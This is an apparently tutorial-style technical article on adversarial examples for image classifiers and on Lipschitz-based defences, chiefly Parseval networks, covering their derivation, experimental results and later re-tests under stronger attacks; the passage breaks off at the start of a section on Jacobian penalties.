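# Parseval networks and other architectural defences against adversarial examples, and what they cost in representational power

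## What is an adversarial example, and why would a network's design affect it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The most familiar examples are altered photographs. A person sees no difference between the original and the altered version, but a classifier that recognised the original labels the altered one as an unrelated object. Some defences leave a finished classifier unchanged and add protection around it, such as a step that cleans its inputs. Others change the classifier itself. The best-known early example is Parseval networks, a 2017 design that limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input.

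The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which pass their input through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies a simple non-linear function, called the activation. ReLU, a very common activation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The input x is the list of an image's pixel values. The output F(x) is a list of scores, one for each class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that the label changes abruptly at a decision boundary whereas the scores vary continuously, so a statement about a classifier's sensitivity must be about its scores.

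The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They treated finding one as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is the smallest change to an image that makes the network output a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays within its legal range. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. AlexNet, an influential image classifier of 2012, labelled some of their pictures correctly before the change and as an ostrich after it. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Changes about one-sixteenth that size, computed for the network under attack,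 reduced accuracy to zero. The damage depends on the direction of the change, and random noise almost never lies in a harmful direction.

### Budgets and attacks

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The 2-norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a maximum norm of 0.1 and a 2-norm of 2.8, while turning one white pixel black gives 1 in both norms. Robustness figures for the two norms are therefore not interchangeable.

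The simplest attack takes one step. Training a network means driving down a loss, a number J that is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. The same calculus that tells the trainer how J depends on the weights also tells an attacker how J depends on the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed to shift every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

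η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and η is the perturbation. This is the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a one-layer classifier to 99.9% and of a deeper network to 89.4%.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the attack's success to the input's high dimension. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m. Shifting each pixel by ε, with the signs chosen to match the weights, changes the score by εmn. The perturbation's maximum norm is ε regardless of n, but its effect on the score grows with n, so invisible changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the score. This reasoning is sound for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each image, but *Computing Linear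 Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this. It found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one.

Stronger attacks repeat the step, an approach that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits to Kurakin and colleagues. The standard form today is projected gradient descent, which *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes as a multi-step variant of the gradient-sign attack. It takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and brings the perturbation back within the budget whenever it goes over.

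All these attacks need a usable gradient, so a defence can defeat them just by spoiling it. The apparent robustness that results is called gradient masking. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the usual causes as a step in the computation that has no correct gradient, randomness in the network or its input, and long chains of repeated evaluation that make the gradient vanish or explode. As *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) stresses, the perturbations that would fool the network still exist, but the attack fails to find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single leading conference that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network but had no proof. They found that seven relied on masked gradients, and they developed techniques to get round each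 kind of masking.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Against a randomised defence, for instance, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a different network and apply it to the defended one. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same shape on separate halves of MNIST. Perturbations made for one, enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, fooled the other on 43% of test digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. If perturbations from another network succeed where a direct attack fails, the defence is probably masking its gradients. Such signs are not conclusive, though. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a widely used list of five warning signs misses some cases. The main reason for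 wanting a proof of robustness is that any failed attack may simply have been too weak.

### How far a network can stretch a distance

A proof of robustness needs a limit on how much the scores can move when the input moves a little. The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. It is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a single matrix of weights, this factor in the 2-norm is the largest singular value, also known as the spectral norm. Geometrically, a matrix turns a ball of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and the spectral norm is the length of the ellipsoid's longest half-axis. The offsets cancel when one output is subtracted from another, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so neither adds anything.

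For layers in a chain, the factors multiply. If a layer f has constant a and the next layer g has constant b, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖₂ ≤ b · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ a · b · ‖x − x′‖₂

and the same step, applied again for each further layer, gives L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K for a network of K layers. Szegedy and colleagues introduced this layer-by-layer analysis and applied it to AlexNet. Their bounds for its eight weight layers ran from 2.75 to 11, which looks harmless, but the eight numbers multiply to about 793,000.

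A network's design matters because modest amplification in each layer can compound exponentially with depth. If each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the product of the constants is 1,024 for ten layers and over a million for twenty. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product cannot exceed 1 however deep the network is. The designer can therefore limit amplification across the whole network by constraining each layer separately.

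The product of the layers' spectral norms is only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and often a very poor one. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured how far trained networks are from that case. They trained small ReLU networks, with 20 units per layer, on an artificial problem with two input dimensions, where a fine grid of points can closely approximate the true constant.

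| Layers | Product bound | Constant found on the grid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | about 1,100 |

The measured constant barely changes from four layers to seven, while the bound rises ninefold. Scaman and Virmaux attribute much of the gap to misaligned directions. In an idealised network where each layer has one random dominant direction, they calculate that every activation layer lowers the constant by a factor of about π relative to the bound. Their improved estimate, based on pairs of neighbouring layers, brought the ten-layer figure down to 2,463, still far above 17. They also prove that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even with two layers, so no efficient general method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false.

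The constant is also pessimistic because it describes the worst place in the whole input space, and a network may be much flatter around the images that matter. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) therefore also covers local constants, which apply only to a neighbourhood of one input. These can give a larger safe distance, but they have to be computed afresh for each input. In discussing their AlexNet figures, Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist.

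### From the constant to a certificate

How small is small enough depends on the margin. Suppose the network gives class y the highest score on an image x, and let j be any other class. An attacker adds a perturbation δ. Write a for the resulting change in the score of y, and b for the change in the score of j. Both belong to the same list of scores, so the Lipschitz inequality limits them together:

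√(a² + b²) ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

The lead of y over j shrinks by b − a, which is at most |a| + |b|. For a fixed value of a² + b², the sum |a| + |b| is largest when the two are equal, and then it is √2 · √(a² + b²). The attacker can therefore reduce the lead by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. Since the lead over every rival is at least the margin, the label cannot change as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

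*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves the result in this form. The √2 accounts for the worst case, in which the winning class's score falls and a rival's rises by the same amount. The factor disappears in a two-class problem where the sign of a single score decides the label. Brau and colleagues show that it becomes 2 when both inputs and scores are measured in the maximum norm.

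A margin of 0.3 and a constant of 1 give a certified radius of about 0.21. On an MNIST digit, that covers changing every pixel at once by nearly two grey levels out of 255. With a constant of 100, the same margin gives a radius of about 0.002, which is less than one grey level in one pixel, so the guarantee covers no change made in whole grey levels. Any valid upper bound on L can replace L in the formula and the guarantee still holds, but a looser bound gives a smaller radius. With the product bound for AlexNet, the radius would be negligible for any ordinary margin.

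The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the constant. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises both tenfold and leaves the radius unchanged. Lowering the constant therefore helps only if the margins shrink by a smaller factor. Brau and colleagues say that a useful certificate requires both a network with a known constant and training that produces large margins.

During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class, where L is their upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so the correct class must outscore the others by enough to certify a radius of c. In an ordinary small network, their bound was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find, and the median certified radius was 0.012, although the perturbations found by an attack had a median size of 0.97. After margin training, that ratio fell to 1.42 and the median certified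 radius rose to 1.02. The gap between the bound and the true constant therefore depends on training, and penalising the bound narrows it. They also note that if c is very large, the best solution is a function that gives the same output for every image, which is perfectly stable but useless as a classifier.

### Robust and certifiably robust

A classifier is robust at an input if no perturbation within the budget changes its label. It is certifiable if a procedure can compute, for a given input, a radius within which the label provably cannot change. Brau and colleagues stress that the two properties are independent. A network may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because the distance from an input to the decision boundary has a simple formula, but that distance may be tiny. A certificate also does not show that the label is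 correct. If a network confidently labels a dog as a cat, that label can still be certified.

Researchers therefore report several accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the attacks the experimenters tried. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the share it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. For the same network, norm and budget, the true robust accuracy lies between the last two. Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 images correctly, 60 of those 80 survive an attack, and 45 of those 60 have a certified radius of at least ε. The true robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%. Researchers can narrow this range by finding a stronger attack, which lowers the upper bound, or a better proof, which raises the lower one.

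Adversarial training aims at the upper figure. It trains the network on adversarial examples generated against its current state. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), formulate this as a min-max problem, in which the weights are chosen to minimise the loss at the worst perturbation within the budget. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error of an MNIST network under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But training can only approximate the worst perturbation, so the method gives no guarantee against an attack that finds a worse one.

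Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic robustness guarantee. It classifies many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the majority label. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the certified radius. It works with any base classifier, but each prediction requires a great many evaluations.

The remaining approaches act directly on the Lipschitz constant, through either a penalty or a constraint. A penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the network's sensitivity, so training balances stability against fitting the data. Szegedy and colleagues already suggested penalising each layer's bound. A penalty discourages a large constant but does not rule it out, so one has to compute a bound after training to check how large the constant could be. A constraint restricts a layer's weights to matrices that cannot stretch distances. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep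 Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard proof that a matrix with orthonormal rows has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. A network made entirely of layers with a constant of at most 1 is called 1-Lipschitz, and its certificate for an input is the margin divided by √2, which takes one evaluation of the network to compute. Parseval networks keep the rows of their weight matrices close to orthonormal during training.

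## How does a Parseval network work, and how robust was it?

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, begin with the loss that an attacker tries to raise. Their networks train on the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The log-loss is itself a Lipschitz function of the scores, with a constant of at most √2 in the 2-norm. If the network has a constant of L, then for any image and any perturbation within the budget ε,

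loss under attack ≤ clean loss + √2 · L · ε

With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the loss rises by at most 0.71, so the probability of the correct class falls by about half at worst. With L = 1,000 and the same ε, the bound is 707, which is too large to be useful.

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested penalising each layer's norm but, as Cisse and colleagues note, gave no algorithm and ran no experiment. Parseval networks are designed to keep the Lipschitz constant of each hidden layer at or below 1. The last layer gets only weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so even if every hidden layer meets this target, the whole network's constant can be as large as the last layer's spectral norm.

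### Orthonormal rows

Cisse and colleagues considered it impractical to compute the largest singular value of every weight matrix at every training step, so they chose a family of matrices whose singular values are known in advance. The rows of such a matrix W have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another; that is, WWᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by W preserves the length of the part of the input that lies in the span of the rows and discards the rest, so it cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

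Limiting the length of a weight matrix's rows does not stop the matrix from lengthening its input. Two identical rows of length 1 turn a unit vector that points along them into (1, 1), which has length √2, and a hundred identical rows lengthen it tenfold. Cisse and colleagues distinguish their method on these grounds from weight normalisation, an earlier technique that controls the lengths of the rows but not the angles between them.

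The name comes from signal processing, where a matrix with WWᵀ = I is a Parseval tight frame. Equivalently, ‖Wᵀg‖ = ‖g‖ for every vector g. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by each layer's Wᵀ, and this step does not shrink them if W has orthonormal rows. Cisse and colleagues found that Parseval networks trained in fewer passes over the data than ordinary ones, and suggested that well-conditioned weight matrices were the main reason.

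The paper gives the condition as WᵀW ≈ I, which cannot be right for a matrix with fewer rows than columns. If W has 100 rows and 300 columns, WᵀW is a 300 × 300 matrix of rank at most 100, so it cannot equal the identity. The error doesn't affect the algorithm. WᵀW has the same eigenvalues as WWᵀ plus 200 zeros, so its squared distance from the identity is always exactly 200 greater than that of WWᵀ. Because this difference is constant, both versions have the same gradient and lead to the same update.

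### Convolutions and residual connections

Most layers of an image classifier are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. Cisse and colleagues split the operation into two steps. The first copies out the patch of pixels around every position, and the second multiplies each patch by the same matrix W, whose rows hold the kernels. If those rows are orthonormal, the second step can't increase the distance between two inputs, but the first step still can. With a 3×3 kernel, each pixel belongs to up to nine patches, so the copying can multiply squared distances by nine and distances by three. Parseval networks therefore divide the layer's output by the square root of the number of copies, which is 3 for a 3×3 kernel.

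Some 3×3 kernels need the full division by 3. Nine equal weights of 1/3 form a row of length 1, and they turn a uniform patch of brightness v into 3v. A kernel with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere also has length 1, but it only copies the image. Its Lipschitz constant is already 1, yet the design still shrinks its output to a third. Ten such layers would reduce the signal, and the differences between images, to 1/59,049 of their size. Tsuzuku and colleagues later proved that the true norm of a convolution lies between the norm of W and that norm times the square root of the number of copies of each pixel. They also counted the copies more carefully. A 3×3 kernel that moves two pixels at a time covers each pixel at most four times, so dividing by 2 is enough.

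Residual networks, the type used in the main experiments, pose a different problem. A residual block adds its output to its input and returns x + f(x). Even if f has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and the doubling compounds from block to block. A Parseval network returns a weighted average instead:

αx + (1 − α)f(x), with α between 0 and 1

The Lipschitz constant of the average is at most α + (1 − α) = 1. The network learns the two coefficients of each block. If they no longer sum to 1 after a training step, the algorithm moves them to the nearest valid pair, so 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.8 and 0.2. The averaging weakens the direct path from input to output, which an ordinary residual network leaves at full strength. If α is 0.5 throughout, about a thousandth of the input remains on that path after ten blocks.

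### The correction after each training step

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of images, and take an ordinary step on all the weights and coefficients.
2. In each hidden layer, apply the correction W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.
3. Move the averaging coefficients of each block to the nearest valid values.

The correction is one step of gradient descent on the penalty (β/2)‖WWᵀ − I‖², which is zero when the rows of W are orthonormal (β absorbs a factor of 2 from the differentiation). Cisse and colleagues knew of methods that keep a matrix exactly orthonormal, but judged them too slow for neural networks. They took only one step because minimising the penalty fully after every training step would also be slow, and could move the weights far from where the training step had put them. For large fully connected layers, they reduced the computation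 further by correcting a random subset of the rows each time, and found that 30% of the rows worked well.

The effect is easiest to see on a single singular value. Any matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and Σ holds the singular values. Then WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ, so the correction leaves U and V alone and changes each singular value σ separately:

σ ← σ + βσ(1 − σ²)

Each correction moves the singular values towards 1. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one correction and 0.995 after two. Cisse and colleagues used far smaller values, β = 0.0003 for two of their three main datasets and 0.0001 for the third. One correction with β = 0.0003 changes 0.8 to 0.80009. Close to 1, each correction at that setting removes a fraction 2β, or 0.06%, of the remaining distance from 1. That distance therefore takes about 1,700 steps to fall to 37% of its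 starting size, or a little over four passes through a training set of 50,000 images in batches of 128.

The correction takes four passes out of 200, but ordinary training steps keep changing the weights in the meantime. If they raise a singular value by 0.0001 per step, the correction balances that rise only once the value has reached about 1.14. If every layer of a 28-layer network settled there, the product would be about 39. The constraint is therefore soft, and like any penalty it yields no certificate by itself. Cisse and colleagues report no certified radii, and all their robustness figures are accuracies under attack.

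In practice, the weights seem to come closer to orthonormal in some experiments than in others. Cisse and colleagues plotted the singular values of two layers of a fully connected network and found them tightly concentrated around 1, whereas ordinary training left them widely scattered. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) found on MNIST that, with β = 0.0003, the matrices could be far from orthonormal when the gradients were large relative to the correction, particularly if training stopped early, but that the method still had a useful regularising effect. It also identifies the update at β = 0.5 as one step of Björck's established procedure for orthogonalising matrices. Brau and colleagues add that repeated steps of that size converge quadratically to exact orthogonality, provided that the singular values start between 0 and 1. Repeating them after every weight update is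 the computationally demanding part, and with only a few steps the strict limit is lost. The penalty would have to reach zero to ensure a spectral norm of at most 1, although Luo and colleagues write in 2026 that minimising it is enough.

### Batch normalisation

A larger gap between the theory and the experiments comes from batch normalisation, a standard component of residual networks. During training, it subtracts each channel's average over the batch, divides by the channel's standard deviation s, and multiplies by a learned factor γ. After training, the averages and deviations are fixed, so the layer multiplies each channel by about γ/s and adds an offset. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest |γ|/s over the channels. If a channel has γ = 1 and s = 0.1, the layer multiplies differences in that channel by ten.

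The Parseval bound has no term for this factor. Worse, batch normalisation undoes part of the design. Dividing a convolution's output by 3 also divides its standard deviation by 3, so a normalisation layer placed directly after it restores the original scale, and the division has no effect on the network's output. Equalising the singular values within a layer still has some effect, because normalisation rescales each channel as a whole and generally cannot undo a change in the singular values' relative sizes.

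Cisse and colleagues say that their ordinary networks used batch normalisation, but not whether the Parseval networks did. Tsuzuku and colleagues, who repeated one of the experiments, kept it because, they say, the original evaluation used it. This is plausible, since without normalisation, successive rescaled convolutions would weaken the signals a deep network learns from. If they are right, the networks behind the published figures would not have been guaranteed a Lipschitz constant near 1 even if their weight matrices had been perfectly orthonormal.

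### The original tests

The main tests used three sets of colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs of objects in 10 and 100 classes, each with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Street View House Numbers (SVHN) contains photographed digits, with about 594,000 training images in this set-up and 26,032 test images. The tests used wide residual networks, which have fewer layers and more channels than standard residual networks, with 28 layers for CIFAR and 16 for SVHN. The ordinary networks used for comparison had weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On the two CIFAR sets, Cisse and colleagues also trained a version of each network with one-step adversarial examples replacing half of every batch.

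Cisse and colleagues attacked the networks with the single-step fast gradient sign method. They state the attack's strength as a signal-to-noise ratio, 20·log₁₀(‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂), where x is the image and δ is the perturbation, so a lower number means a stronger attack. At a ratio of 50 the perturbation is 0.3% as long as the image vector, at 40 it is 1%, and at 33 it is 2.2%. For an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of half the full range, a ratio of 40 shifts each pixel by 1.3 grey levels out of 255, and a ratio of 33 shifts it by nearly 3.

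The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Parseval" means the full design, with both orthonormal rows and averaging in the residual blocks.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Network | Clean | Ratio 50 | Ratio 45 | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | ordinary | 95.63 | 90.16 | 85.97 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | Parseval | 96.28 | 93.03 | 90.40 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
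| CIFAR-10 | yes | ordinary | 95.49 | 91.17 | 88.90 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | Parseval | 96.08 | 92.51 | 90.05 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | no | ordinary | 79.70 | 65.76 | 57.27 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | no | Parseval | 80.72 | 72.43 | 66.41 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | ordinary | 79.23 | 67.06 | 62.53 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | Parseval | 80.19 | 73.41 | 67.16 | 58.86 | 39.56 |
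| SVHN | no | ordinary | 98.38 | 97.04 | 95.18 | 92.71 | 88.11 |
| SVHN | no | Parseval | 98.13 | 97.86 | 96.19 | 93.55 | 88.47 |

Without adversarial training, the Parseval network is more accurate than the ordinary one under every attack in the table. The largest gain is 10.8 points, on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 40. On CIFAR-10, the gain is 5.1 points at that ratio and 1.9 at a ratio of 33. Clean accuracy also rises on both CIFAR sets, which is unusual for a defence.

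A Parseval network without adversarial training does better than an ordinary network with it against weak attacks, but much worse against stronger ones. On CIFAR-10, the Parseval network is 90.40% accurate under a weak attack, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 45, and the adversarially trained network is 88.90% accurate. Under a stronger attack, with a ratio of 33, their accuracies are 69.10% and 84.87%. The same reversal occurs on CIFAR-100. Cisse and colleagues conclude that the Lipschitz penalty protects the immediate neighbourhood of each image, while adversarial training helps against larger perturbations.

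The Parseval networks paper recommends combining its method with adversarial training against strong attacks, but the figures support that only in part. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 33, the combination scores 84.53%, slightly below adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100 it scores 39.56%, which is 12 points below adversarial training alone and also below the Parseval network without adversarial training. A variant with orthonormal rows but ordinary sums instead of averages in the residual blocks scores 52.60% in the same test, so the averaging may be at fault. The low score could also be an unlucky run, because the table gives one figure per cell and no measure of variation between runs. Without adversarial training, the averaging seems to help, since the variant with ordinary sums falls to 61.38% on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 33, below the undefended network.

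The paper's text also says that Parseval networks beat ordinary ones on clean images in all the datasets, and it gives 98.44% for SVHN. Its table lists 98.13% for the full design and 97.91% for the variant with ordinary sums, both below the ordinary network's 98.38%. The differences are small. The 0.25-point drop on SVHN and the 0.65-point rise on CIFAR-10 each amount to 65 test images.

The more serious weakness is the one-step sign attack used to test the networks. Cisse and colleagues justify it by arguing that one-step perturbations transfer well between networks, which makes them a reasonable model of an attacker who does not know the network. They describe an iterated version but report no results for it. The attack is also poorly matched to the design, which limits stretching in the 2-norm. The sign attack is the best single step for the maximum norm, because it changes every pixel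 by the same amount. An attacker limited in the 2-norm would, to a first approximation, do more damage by concentrating the same total change on the pixels with the largest gradients.

### Re-tests under stronger attacks

In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues tested a Parseval network against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small perturbation by numerical optimisation. They ran the attack for 100 iterations and used the SVHN set-up of Cisse and colleagues, with the same 16-layer architecture and β = 0.0001. The table gives accuracies in per cent for three limits on the perturbation's 2-norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

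| Training method | Clean | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.31 | 72.38 | 20.98 | 2.02 |
| Parseval | 98.30 | 71.35 | 17.92 | 0.94 |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.27 | 73.66 | 20.35 | 1.39 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.38 | 86.90 | 55.11 | 17.69 |

The Parseval network does slightly worse than plain weight decay at every budget. A budget of 0.2 is equivalent to changing all 3,072 values of an image by a little under one grey level. Cisse and colleagues reported 88.47% accuracy after one step at a signal-to-noise ratio of 33, which corresponds to a 2-norm of about 0.62 for an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of half the range. With a smaller budget, 100 iterations reduce accuracy to 17.92%. The two figures come from separately trained networks, but training differences would normally explain far less than a 70-point gap.

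Lipschitz-margin training, the method Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed, held up much better, though its clean accuracy was two points lower. They attribute the difference to their method enlarging the margins as well as limiting the constant, and to its bound including the batch normalisation layers, which the other methods leave free to cancel the penalty. Its certified radius exceeded 0.029 for more than half of the test images, a level they could not certify for the networks trained in the other ways. The comparison covers only one dataset and one attack without random restarts, and it comes from the developers of a competing method. A stronger attack could only lower the figures, so the result for Parseval is unlikely to understate its robustness, though the ranking could differ on other data.

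*Laplacian Networks* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2018) re-tested Parseval training with more favourable results. It also proposed its own method, which penalises abrupt changes from one layer to the next in the distances between images of different classes. The researchers trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds per method, and confirmed that Parseval training raises clean accuracy. Networks that combined Parseval training with the new penalty were the most robust, both under the one-step attack and under DeepFool, an iterated attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

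Lassance and colleagues changed the original Parseval training. They set β to 0.01, which reduces the time to correct an error near 1 from about 1,700 steps to 50. This stronger correction may explain part of the better result. They also corrected whole matrices, fixed the averaging coefficients at 0.5, and kept batch normalisation. In a separate test of random failures, each unit had some probability of failing after every block. When 40% of the units failed, the Parseval networks were less accurate than the ordinary ones. Lassance and colleagues also question the basic idea, because trained networks both expand and contract distances on the way from input to output, and a rule that allows only contraction could lower performance.

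In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Liang and Huang reviewed the original results and concluded that Parseval training improves robustness only slightly in most cases and reduces it in some. That is fair for SVHN and for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, but it understates the gain of nearly 11 points on CIFAR-100. They did not retest Parseval networks, because the norm of the reshaped matrix W may differ from the true norm of the convolution. The same discrepancy makes the division by 3 wasteful.

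The closest method that Liang and Huang did test is singular value clipping, which computes the true singular values of a convolution and reduces any above a chosen ceiling to that ceiling. They set the ceiling to 1 and attacked four CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, allowing it to change each pixel by up to one grey level. Clipping raised robust accuracy from 37.0% to 41.7% for one architecture, hardly changed it for a second, and lowered it by 6 and 8 points for the other two. When the attack could change each pixel by up to four grey levels, every network trained with a norm penalty had practically zero accuracy. Liang and Huang also found that networks made robust through adversarial training had layer norms as large as those of undefended networks, or larger. A network can therefore be empirically robust without a small norm in every layer, although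 a proof of robustness based on the product of the norms still requires small norms.

### Better use of capacity?

Cisse and colleagues also claim that Parseval networks make better use of their full capacity. Their evidence comes from fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, with four hidden layers of 2,048 units each. They recorded the activations in each layer and counted how many directions, starting with those of greatest variance, it takes to account for 99% of the total variance. The table gives that number as a percentage of all dimensions.

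| Hidden layer | Weight decay | Weight decay and adversarial training | Parseval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 89.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 82.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56.0 |

In the third layer, the Parseval network spreads its variance over about 1,680 directions, and the network with weight decay over about ten. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the network with weight decay may have already reduced each image to roughly one number per class. The Parseval network's activations in that layer occupy 81.9% of the available directions over the whole dataset but 30.6% within a single class. Cisse and colleagues suggest that this makes the classes easier to separate.

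Much of the contrast follows from the constraint. The matrices between hidden layers are square here, and a square matrix with orthonormal rows only rotates or reflects the cloud, so any flattening there comes from ReLU. The count also depends on scale, so a low count does not show that a network has lost the other directions. Suppose a layer passes one direction on at full size and shrinks an equally variable one to a twentieth. The second direction then has 1/400 of the first one's variance, so a count with a 99% threshold leaves it out, but its information remains and the next layer can enlarge it again.

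A high count also does not show greater representational power, which is the set of functions a design can express. The table only describes the activations of particular trained networks on particular images. An unconstrained layer can use every matrix with orthonormal rows that a constrained layer of the same shape can, so the constraint can only remove functions from the set. Whether it removes any that matter for classifying images depends on the activation function as well as the weights.

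Parseval networks reached 96% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which shows that nearly orthonormal weights are compatible with high accuracy. But a Lipschitz constant of 1 was not enforced, because the last layer was unconstrained, the correction was weak and the networks probably used batch normalisation. The results therefore do not show how much accuracy would be lost if the limit were enforced. Liang and Huang report 72.2% clean accuracy for a later network whose convolutions are exactly orthogonal.

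Researchers also disagree over whether using more dimensions is desirable. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that a layer whose singular values are all close to 1 cannot discard features the task does not need, and they cite an argument that such features are a cause of adversarial examples. The adversarially trained network in the table fits their view, since it gained robustness while using 0.4% of its dimensions in the upper layers. Cisse and colleagues call that result intriguing and infer that adversarial training and Parseval training make networks robust in different ways.

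Later work has also used the penalty for its effect on training. *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to agents that learn by trial and error on a changing series of tasks. The Lipschitz limit is a drawback there, because a function that can only vary slowly may be too simple for the task. The paper tries several ways of loosening the limit, including one that requires orthogonality only within groups of neurons, and gives it up for faster learning.

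## Which other changes to penalties and activations have been tried?

Parseval training acts on each layer's weights, regardless of the input images. Other penalties act on the slope of the network at its training images. This slope is the Jacobian J, a matrix of derivatives with one row per class score and one column per pixel. A small perturbation δ to an image changes the scores by about Jδ, so the spectral norm of J is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small change to that image. Other researchers have replaced the activation function or changed how the network combines its predictions. None of these methods yields a certificate by itself, so the evidence for them comes from testing them against attacks.

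### Penalties on the slope at each training image

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first tried to clean the images. They trained a separate network to turn adversarial MNIST digits back into the originals, and it removed at least 90% of the errors the attack had caused. But an attacker who treated the cleaner and the classifier as one network needed smaller perturbations than before. For a convolutional classifier, the average distortion fell from 0.095 to 0.038. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the classifier itself had to become less sensitive, and proposed training it on

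loss + λ · ‖∂y/∂x‖_F

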